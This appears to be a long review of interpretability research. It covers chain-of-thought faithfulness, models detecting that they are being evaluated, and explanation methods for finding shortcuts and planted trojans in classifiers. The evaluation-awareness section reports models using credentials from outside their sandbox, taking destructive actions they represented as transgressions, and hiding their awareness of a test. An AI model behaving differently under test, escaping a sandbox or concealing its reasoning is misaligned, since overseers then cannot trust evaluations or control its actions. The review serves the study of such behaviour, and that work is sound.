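Young repeated the test with six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, including DeepSeek-R1. The models answered 498 questions from two standard collections in 41,832 runs, and hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's training than on its size. Models acknowledged 53.9% of the hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency.

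These rates are mostly higher than the ones from 2025, but they don't show that the leading commercial models have improved, because none of those models were among the 12 tested. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints about the user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. People can reasonably disagree about whether "the user seems to think it's B" admits that the user's opinion influenced the answer or only mentions that opinion.

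In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of cases in the reasoning text but in only 28.6% in the final answer. Someone who sees only the answer would miss most of them. Young thinks the gap means that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

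Even a model that acknowledged every hint could still be unfaithful in the rest of its reasoning. Hints are easy to test because the experimenter put them there. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tests more broadly whether the steps in a chain of thought are necessary for the answer and whether they are sufficient for it, in 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. The method also works on commercial models that outsiders can only prompt. If a model gives the same answer when a step is missing or wrong, that step may not have contributed to the answer.

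Chains of thought can still be useful to someone monitoring a model. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text doesn't have to match the computation exactly, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. If chains of thought mention a model's dangerous plans half the time, they are worth reading, but the absence of a plan from the text is not good evidence that the model has none.

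### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Developers publish a system card with each major model, reporting the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and the model's behaviour when it acts on a computer. The results could be misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The horse Clever Hans responded to cues his questioners gave unintentionally, whereas such a model would be responding to the test itself.

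Recent models increasingly output statements that they might be in a test. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, did this more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

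Some improvements in scores are hard to interpret because a model may have recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model, and most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the scenario as a test more often. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%, but its outputs expressed less suspicion of being tested, so recognising the test probably doesn't fully explain the low rates.

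When a model suspects it is being evaluated but doesn't say so, only internal evidence can reveal the suspicion. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model often showed awareness of being evaluated and did not always put it into words. The card also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out. Behavioural tests had shown the actions. The internal evidence counts against the most charitable explanation, that the model didn't know they were wrong, though it depends on Anthropic having interpreted the activations correctly.

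Anthropic has also used sparse autoencoders to search for problems during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". A companion page, *Section 4b*, describes an automatic system that sampled transcripts from training, picked out those in which a feature of interest was in the top 1% of its range, then grouped them and filtered them for worrying behaviour. Such a threshold always flags some transcripts, even in a harmless model, so the flags are only a guide to which ones are worth reading.

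To find out whether recognising a test changes behaviour, researchers can suppress the recognition and run the test again. An Anthropic system card from February 2026 has a section on doing this, with repeated tests for deception, sycophancy and knowledge of biology. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report a striking result of this kind. They use a new tool, the Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model is disposed to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

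$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ stands for the activations at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the earlier activations would affect the final ones. The researchers average it over positions and 1,000 prompts, so that $J_\ell$ reflects the model's general dispositions and not its use of a concept in a single text. The matrix $W_U$ is the model's own conversion of final activations into scores for each token, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while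 introspecting, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared neither in the prompt nor in the answer.

In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had not written. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before, so the model's original good result had depended at least partly on representing the situation as unreal. This conclusion requires that removing unrelated representations of similar strength doesn't have the same effect, since any interference might disturb a model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens on other models. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to get high scores from biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code.

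Nobody knows how often models recognise a test without any detectable sign of it. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. The lens can't settle this because it directly identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in about the first third of the network. It also covers only part of what a model does. In Anthropic's summary of the research, a model that could not use the representations found by the lens still spoke fluently and interacted normally, but lost its more complex reasoning. A shortcut that uses the remaining automatic processing might never appear in the lens as a word.

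## Can explanations reveal a failure that nobody was looking for?

Suppose an engineer at a hospital receives a trained network that grades arthritis on knee X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, and the engineer has no reason to suspect it. Adebayo and colleagues built their experiments around this situation. The flaw is harder to find here than in the language-model audits, where the auditor was asked to find one. An explanation would also be most valuable here, because an engineer who already suspects the tag doesn't need one and can paste the tag onto other X-rays to see whether the grades change.

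### Three planted signals

The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew which models had one. They used three tasks: estimating a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in the knee, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task they added a signal, either a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of a single class. They sorted the trained models into flawed and normal by the spurious score, which is the share of other images whose predicted class changes to that one when the signal is added.

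The researchers then compared explanations in four ways. Write $E_{\text{flawed}}$ and $E_{\text{normal}}$ for the explanations of the two kinds of model, $x^{+}$ for an image with the signal, $x^{-}$ for an image without it, and $m$ for the ideal explanation of a flawed model, which marks only the signal. With $S$ as a measure of similarity:

$$\text{K-SSD} = S\big(E_{\text{flawed}}(x^{+}),\, m\big) \qquad \text{CCM} = S\big(E_{\text{flawed}}(x^{-}),\, E_{\text{normal}}(x^{-})\big)$$

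$$\text{FAM} = S\big(E_{\text{normal}}(x^{+}),\, E_{\text{flawed}}(x^{+})\big) \qquad \text{FAM-GT} = S\big(E_{\text{normal}}(x^{+}),\, m\big)$$

The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) should be high, since a flawed model's heatmap ought to highlight the tag when an image contains one. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) applies when an engineer only has images without the tag. A high CCM means the flawed model's explanations look like a normal model's, so the engineer gets no warning. FAM and FAM-GT measure the risk of false alarms. High values mean a normal model's explanations look as if the model relied on the spurious signal.

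For heatmaps, $S$ is the structural similarity index, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image) and Guided Backprop (which drops negative values while passing the gradient back through the network). The first three gave similar results, so the table shows their range for each task:

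| Signal and measure | Bone age | Knee | Dogs | Guided Backprop, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Tag, CCM | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51–0.55 | 0.45–0.47 | 0.59–0.68 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.29–0.31 | 0.13–0.35 |
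| Blur, CCM | 0.24–0.29 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.64–0.71 |
| Blur, FAM | 0.47–0.49 | 0.33–0.38 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.51–0.73 |

When an image had a tag, the flawed models' heatmaps highlighted it, but the normal models' heatmaps often did too. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient's similarity to the ideal map, which is dark except at the tag, was 0.71 for flawed models and 0.76 for normal ones, even though the normal models ignored the tag. A bright tag was therefore weak evidence that a model used it. Part of this may be an artefact of the measure, because any mostly dark heatmap will resemble the ideal map. Integrated gradients distinguished the models better on the hand X-rays, scoring 0.67 for flawed models and 0.46 for normal ones. No method scored above 0.35 for blur, so even an evaluator who suspected that a model relied on blur could hardly have confirmed it.

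Concept tests with TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the evaluator tested for them, and did not falsely flag normal models. They failed to detect blur, although TCAV should handle a signal spread across the image better than a heatmap does. When the evaluator tested only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of flawed and normal models did not differ significantly. Software can propose concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but when Adebayo and colleagues tried this, it isolated the tag in only 25% of images and did not work for stripes or blur.

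Influence functions ranked more tagged training images near the top when a flawed model received a tagged test image. However, flawed models also did better on a common check of these rankings, which measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image. A high share is normally reassuring, but here it rose because all the tagged training images came from one class.

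### Is a different heatmap a warning?

CCM is the measure that matters for the engineer, but its values are hard to interpret. For tags, three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, roughly weak similarity on the researchers' scale. Taken literally, these scores mean that the flawed models' heatmaps looked quite different from the normal models', even on images without a tag. Yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps gave no warning, which fits only the values for Guided Backprop.

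Their conclusion could still be right. Two networks can have different heatmaps because their training started from different random numbers, even if neither relies on a tag. Comparing normal models with each other would test this. If pairs of normal models also scored about 0.37, the tag would have made no difference to the heatmaps, but if they scored 0.8, it would have clearly changed them. The researchers trained five models of each kind but do not report this comparison. Even a clear difference might not help the engineer, who has no normal model for comparison and would have to notice that one model's heatmaps were odd.

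Adebayo and colleagues also report that FAM was generally higher than CCM. This does not support their inference that heatmaps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal a flaw when the signal is absent, because a low CCM leaves a greater chance of a warning.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found that a high CCM is no more informative. They made some artificial heatmaps that identified the shortcut perfectly wherever it could appear, and others that were pure noise. The perfect heatmaps had a CCM of 0.991 and the noise had 0.996.

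Their alternative is to train a classifier to take the place of the human evaluator. It receives an explanation and has to decide whether the model behind it is flawed. If the classifier is good enough, its loss (measured in bits) is approximately

$$\ell \approx 1 - D_{\text{JS}}\big(P_{\text{flawed}},\, P_{\text{normal}}\big)$$

where $P_{\text{flawed}}$ and $P_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of model. $D_{\text{JS}}$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 if these distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy as the score. Guessing gives 0.5.

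They planted three signals in pictures of simple shapes: a small square in the corner, a stripe, and random noise over the whole image. For each signal they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal models. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the other 30. The accuracies, across the three signals, were:

| Explanation method | Flat shapes (dSprites) | Solid shapes (3dshapes) |
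|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training examples | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

The explanations therefore contained information about the flaw. For the solid shapes, the flaw was detectable from the heatmaps in at least 98% of cases, even when the image had no planted signal and belonged to a class that the signal never accompanied. But Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those heatmaps that would have alerted a person.

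An auditor could not simply copy this method, because it needs many examples of flawed models. The classifier also learned from models with the same planted signal as the test models, so the signal was not unknown in the engineer's sense, even though it might be absent from a picture. A stricter test would train the classifier on models with squares and stripes, then try it on models with noise. An auditor who suspected a particular signal could train flawed models for comparison, but it would be much less work to add the signal to some images and see what the model does.

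The accuracies also come from tests on equal numbers of flawed and normal models. If 5 models in 100 were flawed and the classifier judged 80% of each kind correctly, it would flag 4 flawed models and 19 normal ones, a precision of 17%. Using many explanations from each model might improve precision, though explanations from the same model may well share the same errors.

### What people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew that the model might rely on spurious signals and others did not. They had SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

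| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Flawed model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Flawed model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had a hint and used TCAV rejected the flawed model, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues stress that the other groups failed to reject it, but explanations had some effect on people without a hint. These people gave the flawed model a median of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with none, and the researchers mark these differences as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they also rated the flawed model a point lower than the normal one. With influential images, they gave both models a 3, so the images may only have made them more cautious in general. A rating of 3 would probably not stop anyone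 from using the model. The medians are also rough, since people who had a hint but no explanation preferred the flawed model.

People can do better when they know what kind of flaw to look for. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), participants compared pairs of text classifiers whose measured gender bias was 17.1%, 5.5% or 0.7%. Using explanations, they picked the less biased classifier more often than chance. But the instructions defined bias and asked specifically about gender, so participants didn't have to discover the flaw themselves.

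Extra material can also make a flaw harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, gave 83 people a model's predictions to help them judge whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. The model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass, and used no other information. It was 93.7% accurate, which is lower than the 94.8% it would have scored by predicting that everyone would pass.

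One group had only basic facts about the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction. A second group also had the model's accuracy statistics. A third had all of this plus charts of the candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the material was correct, but none of it helped people judge whether the model was fair. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups. Nobody worked out the rule completely.

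The researchers deliberately left out feature importances, which would have exposed the rule, so the study did not test attributions. It does show that whoever selects the material can hide a flaw without saying anything false. Explanations with no useful content can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 online participants, including one with wolves and huskies, in which such explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions.

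### Having software name the shortcut

Since people often miss what is in a heatmap, software could look for patterns and put them into words. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe such a pipeline for classifiers of sound:

1. Divide each recording into pieces of 100 milliseconds, mask different pieces, and estimate which ones matter most to the classifier's output. (LIME does much the same with patches of a picture.)
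2. Keep the most important tenth of the recording and silence the rest.
3. Have six audio-language models describe in words what is left.
4. For each of the six, have a language model condense the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts that recur in that class and set it apart.
5. Keep the concepts that at least three of the six produced.

Nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance. To test the pipeline, the researchers paired five target sounds with sounds that often accompany them, such as applause with laughter. For each pair they trained one classifier on recordings of the target with its companion and another on recordings without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse when the companion was missing. The scores below are the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all the other sounds:

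| Target and companion | Companion present | Companion absent | Concepts from the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

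The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the pipeline clearly identified three of them. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", which might lead an evaluator to the wind if they listened to the recordings. One of the six audio models output "wind", but the pipeline discarded that answer because three models had to agree.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but their design made it unlikely that any would be counted. When a classifier had been trained without the companion sound, the pipeline passed if its concepts included the target, whatever other concepts it produced. For one such classifier, trained to detect applause, it also produced "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The researchers think that "explosion" was misidentified applause and "beep" was music cut short. They present "crowd noise" and "beep" as signs that the pipeline can find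 unexpected shortcuts, but they did not test whether the classifier relied on either. An evaluator would have had to investigate all three concepts.

The experiment also lacks an important control. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the researchers apparently explained only recordings that contained no laughter, so the word "laughter" was very unlikely to appear, yet they emphasise that it never did. A better control would explain the same classifier's answers on recordings with laughter. Only the dog and clock pair comes close, because the recordings contained clocks, the classifier had not learned to use them, and no clock appeared among the concepts. One such case is too few to estimate how often the pipeline would raise false alarms.

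A list of concepts does give the evaluator something to test. *UNMASK* (2026) has a quick screening test for text classifiers, which looks at examples where a cue is present but the label it usually accompanies is wrong:

$$r_{\text{present}} = P\big(\text{answer} = y_k \,\big|\, \text{cue present, true label} \neq y_k\big)$$

If this rate is significantly higher than the rate without the cue, the model may rely on the cue, and the cue moves on to more demanding tests with altered texts. The same calculation works for the X-rays. Model B flags all 20 healthy patients with a tag and none of the 780 without one. Model A would flag about 2.5% of each group if its false alarms were unrelated to tags. Like sorting the X-rays by tag, this test needs some patients who don't fit the pattern.

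### When every explanation looks right

The audio pipeline could identify laughter as a cue only because the recordings contained laughter. An evaluator's data may not contain the cue a model uses, particularly if another company trained the model and did not share its training data. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) argues that a user can then agree with every prediction and every explanation while the model still has a hidden shortcut.

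A small change to model B illustrates this. Let model C give the tag and the opacity equal weight:

$$\text{score} = 3 \times \text{tag} + 3 \times \text{opacity} - 1.5$$

At a hospital without tags, C scores 1.5 for every patient with an opacity and -1.5 for everyone else. If all the sick patients and no healthy ones have an opacity, its precision and recall are both 1.0. The heatmaps are faithful and highlight the cloudy lung, so a radiologist would rightly approve of each one. But if the hospital starts using tags, C will flag every patient who wears one. The explanations did not reveal this because they covered only patients without tags, for whom the tag contributed nothing to the score.

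Linhardt and colleagues' remedy, which they call Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization (EGEM), does not require anyone to find the shortcut. It keeps the parts of the model that were active in explanations the user has accepted and weakens the rest. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activation $a_i$ of each unit by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$ is the average squared activation on the user's data and $\lambda$ sets how aggressive the pruning is. In C, the tag is never active at the hospital without tags, so its factor is 0 and the shortcut disappears. If 20% of patients have an opacity and $\lambda$ is 0.05, the opacity's factor is 0.2/0.25, or 0.8. A patient with an opacity then scores 0.9, which is still positive. But with a $\lambda$ of 0.2 the factor falls to 0.5 and the score to exactly 0, so C would miss every sick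 patient.

In real networks, one unit often contributes to both legitimate features and shortcuts. A second version, PCA-EGEM, therefore prunes combinations of units that vary little in the user's data. The researchers tested both versions on models with known shortcuts, using up to 700 images per class without the shortcut feature. One model for recognising handwritten digits had learned to associate a small mark in the corner with the number 8. It lost about 30% of its accuracy when every test image had the mark, while the pruned models lost almost none.

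Results on harder tasks were mixed. In a skin-lesion classifier that relied partly on coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method that raised accuracy on images with patches by more than 10 percentage points, and no method removed the effect entirely. Ordinary retraining on clean images hardly helped, so retraining on data without a cue is not enough to stop a model from relying on it. For a classifier that associated a grey frame with mountain bikes, no method improved accuracy on framed pictures.

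Pruning can also remove a rare but legitimate feature. If none of the user's patients had a rare sign of disease, EGEM would weaken the model's response to that sign just as it weakens the response to a tag. The user can measure the loss of accuracy on clean data, but cannot measure the benefit without examples of the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest accepting a loss of 1% to 5% as a rule of thumb.

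### Making the missing inputs

Another approach is to generate inputs that provoke a model's mistakes, which does not require data containing the cue. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on an image classifier with 12 trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the texture of jellybeans. The other four were ordinary objects. For instance, the altered training data labeled any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

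The researchers first gave 16 attribution methods an easy version of the task, using pictures that already contained a patch. They checked how well each heatmap matched the patch's true location, using as a baseline an edge detector, which marks outlines and ignores the classifier. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. LIME and a few others did slightly better than the edge detector on average.

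Casper and colleagues then tried nine methods that create or find trigger-like images without any examples of the trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and chose the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. None of the methods led people to the right answer more than half the time on average, and none worked reliably when the trigger was a style. Finding a real flaw would probably be harder, since there would be no list of options, and Casper and colleagues note that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations.

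One of the methods, SNAFUE, also found mistakes that nobody had planted. It generates artificial patches that push a classifier towards a chosen wrong answer, then searches a large collection of photographs for ones that produce similar activations. It pastes these onto other pictures to check whether they cause the same wrong answer. These tests showed that adding a cat could make a classifier label an envelope as a carton, and that adding a young child could make it label a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Presumably the training photographs included cats in cartons and children on tricycles.

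SNAFUE selected 50,000 photographs in a search across all 1,000 of the classifier's categories, and 3,451 of them (about 7%) produced the intended mistake at least half the time. The search targeted pairs of categories that the classifier already tended to confuse, and mistakes between unrelated categories were much harder to provoke. A person also has to work out what the successful photographs have in common. When Casper and colleagues used a captioning model and ChatGPT for this step, the software recognised the cats and the children. For a set of red cars that the classifier confused with fiddler crabs, the software named the objects but missed some of the qualities they shared.

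## What do explanations add to tests that look only at outputs?

Evaluators can learn a lot from a model's outputs without explaining them. They can test the model on data from other sources, score it separately on different groups of inputs, use software to search for groups on which it does badly, check it against a list of required behaviours, or change one thing in an input and see whether the answer changes. An explanation is worth the effort only if it adds something these tests lack, such as the first sign of a problem or a cause that someone can fix. Model B, the X-ray classifier that relies on a metal tag, is a convenient model to try these tests on because we know its flaw.

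### Outside data and scores by group

Testing B on outside data requires labelled X-rays from a hospital that uses tags differently. At a hospital without tags, B's recall falls from 0.9 to 0, so one such test would be enough to reject it. But the result wouldn't show why recall fell, because a different scanner or mix of patients can also lower it, and an engineer would fix those problems differently. A heatmap that was bright over the tag would point to the tag as the cause.

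Scores by group don't require a second hospital, but somebody has to record whether each patient in the test set wears a tag. Delzer and Bender define a group as one combination of the true class and the cue, so the 1,000 X-rays form four groups. If $\text{acc}_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$ and there are $G$ groups,

$$\text{average group accuracy} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} \text{acc}_g \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{acc}_g$$

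The table compares B with model A, which judges by the lungs. It assumes that A's mistakes have nothing to do with tags.

| Group | Images | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, tag | 180 | 90% | 100% |
| Healthy, tag | 20 | 97.5% | 0% |
| Sick, no tag | 20 | 90% | 0% |
| Healthy, no tag | 780 | 97.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 1,000 | 96% | 96% |
| Average group accuracy | | 93.75% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 90% | 0% |

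Both models have the same ordinary accuracy because 960 of the images belong to the two groups that B always gets right. Worst-group accuracy shows a very large difference between them. Marking which images have tags would be quick once somebody suspected that a model relied on the tags, and an explanation can raise that suspicion.

### Searching for weak groups

Slice discovery tries to find the weak groups without any labels for the cue. A slice is a group of examples that share an attribute, such as "patients without chest drains". The software receives a trained classifier and a set of examples with their true classes, and looks for slices on which the classifier does badly and which a person would recognise as a group. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

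1. Convert every input into a list of numbers with a model that has learned from images and text together, such as CLIP, so that pictures and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. Cluster the inputs by these numbers, the true classes and the classifier's predictions, so that a cluster tends to contain similar inputs on which the classifier makes the same mistake.
3. Use the text half of the same model to describe each cluster in words.

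The researchers tried Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting had at least one known weak slice, which was rare in the training data, lacked a cue that usually accompanied the class, or had many wrong labels. Domino identified only 36% of the slices, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and it produced the slice's exact name in 35% of settings. Eyuboglu and colleagues still prefer automatic discovery to the usual practice of looking through heatmaps, which they consider slow and prone to confirmation bias.

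B's 40 mistakes fall into two slices, healthy patients with tags and sick patients without them. Domino could find these slices only if its image-and-text model represented tags. A model trained on X-rays and radiologists' reports might not, since radiologists have little reason to mention tags. The sick patients in the second slice also have nothing visible in common except the missing tag. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that the absence of a chest drain is similarly hard to identify from an image.

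Slice discovery also works only if the model makes mistakes. Suppose every sick patient in the test set had a tag and no healthy patient did. B would then get every image right, so there would be no weak slice to find, and the two groups in the table that reveal B's reliance on the tag would be empty. A faithful heatmap would still be bright over the tag. This is probably the strongest reason to use explanations alongside output-based tests, because here only the explanation can reveal the problem without a prior suspicion or data that break the pattern.

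### Checklists and altered inputs

A behavioural checklist is a list of rules that a model's outputs should obey, with a batch of test inputs for each rule. For a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, one rule might be that the answer must stay the same when an actor's name is changed, and another that it should change when "good" becomes "not good". A checklist for a model that reads X-rays might require the same answer after a slight rotation, a darker exposure or a change of date stamp. For many such rules, testers only need to compare the model's answers with each other, so the test images don't need diagnosis labels.

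A checklist would catch B only if the people who wrote it had thought of hospital tags. But once one developer uses a heatmap to discover that a model relies on these tags, every other developer can add them to the checklist and test for them without making heatmaps.

The most direct test of B is to change one thing in an input, for example by pasting in a tag, but this requires a hypothesis. Evaluators also check explanations this way, so explanations and input changes work better as stages of one investigation than as alternatives.

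### Which images fail, and where the cue is

A slice shows which images a model gets wrong, but it may not show which cue misled the model or where in the image that cue is. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) uses heatmaps to locate the cue. The method requires a named attribute, such as the patient's sex, and three networks: the model under audit, a reference model that learns the same task from data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label, and an attribute model that learns to predict the attribute.

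The researchers divide each network's heatmap into a grid and rank the cells by relevance. Write $u$, $v$ and $w$ for the rankings from the audited model, the attribute model and the reference model. They fit a straight line that predicts $u$ from $w$ and keep what is left over, $r_{u|w}$. They do the same for $v$, then correlate the two remainders:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\; r_{v|w}\big)$$

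A high value means that the audited model and the attribute model emphasise the same places more than the task would explain. Each cell's contribution to the correlation gives a map for that image. Software then groups images with similar maps, because averaging all the maps would hide a cue that appears in different places in different images. For B, with "wears a tag" as the attribute, the maps should be bright over the tag, and patients with tags in different places should fall into different groups.

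In one of the five datasets, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The researchers chose the training images so that 90% of the patients with fluid were women and 90% of those without were men. The resulting models were 37 to 41 percentage points less accurate in their worst group than in their best. In the maps, the evidence related to sex was mainly around the breast shadow and in lower regions outside the lungs, while the evidence related to the task was in the lungs. Scores by group would have revealed the gap in accuracy, but not where in the images this evidence was.

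Achara and colleagues also used the groups to choose which images an auditor should inspect first. The top fifth of the images contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of all the errors, depending on the dataset and the network, compared with about 20% expected in a random fifth.

The evidence that the maps mark what the models use is mixed. Achara and colleagues covered the eighth of each image with the highest shortcut contribution and remeasured the gap between the best and worst groups. For one of the two chest X-ray networks, covering cells chosen from the maps for groups of images shrank the gap by 5.9 percentage points, but covering random cells shrank it by 5.7. For the other network, the gap shrank by 7.3 points, while random covering widened it by 23.2. On tissue samples, covering the supposed shortcut widened the gap for both networks, perhaps because a colour cast has no particular location.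 Achara and colleagues warn against treating a positive contribution as proof of a cause.

They also weakened the shortcut regions inside the trained networks and strengthened the task regions, without retraining. After five rounds, the gap for one chest X-ray network fell from 36.9 points to 16.6, and accuracy hardly changed. But the reference model, which the method requires, had a gap of only about 10 points. Anyone with enough balanced data to train the reference model could use it instead of the audited model.

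An auditor who doesn't know which attribute to test can't start with this method. Achara and colleagues suggest first running slice discovery to find candidate attributes, then making maps for each one.

### How a diagnosis can lead to a repair

Delzer and Bender tested whether correction methods that use explanations produce better models than methods that don't. They compared five methods, all of which start with a trained classifier that relies on a shortcut.

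Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, doesn't use explanations. It replaces the usual aim of training, a low average loss, with a low loss in the worst group:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss}_\theta(x, y) \,\big|\, (x, y) \in g\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. In practice, the method gives extra weight to groups with high losses, so the 40 patients B gets wrong would count much more. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which doesn't use explanations either, retrains only the network's last layer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. In that set the opacity still predicts disease but the tag doesn't, so B's weights of 3 and 1 should shift towards the opacity.

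P-ClArC fixes every image's activations at the same value along the concept activation vector for the cue. In B this would remove the tag's 3 points. No score could then exceed 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, so B would call everyone healthy until someone retrained the part of the model after the correction. RR-ClArC uses the same direction, $v$, but adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2$$

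The gradient measures how the output $f$ changes with the activations $a$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For B, the expression in brackets is 3 and the penalty is $9\lambda$. The penalty is zero only when the tag has no effect on the score.

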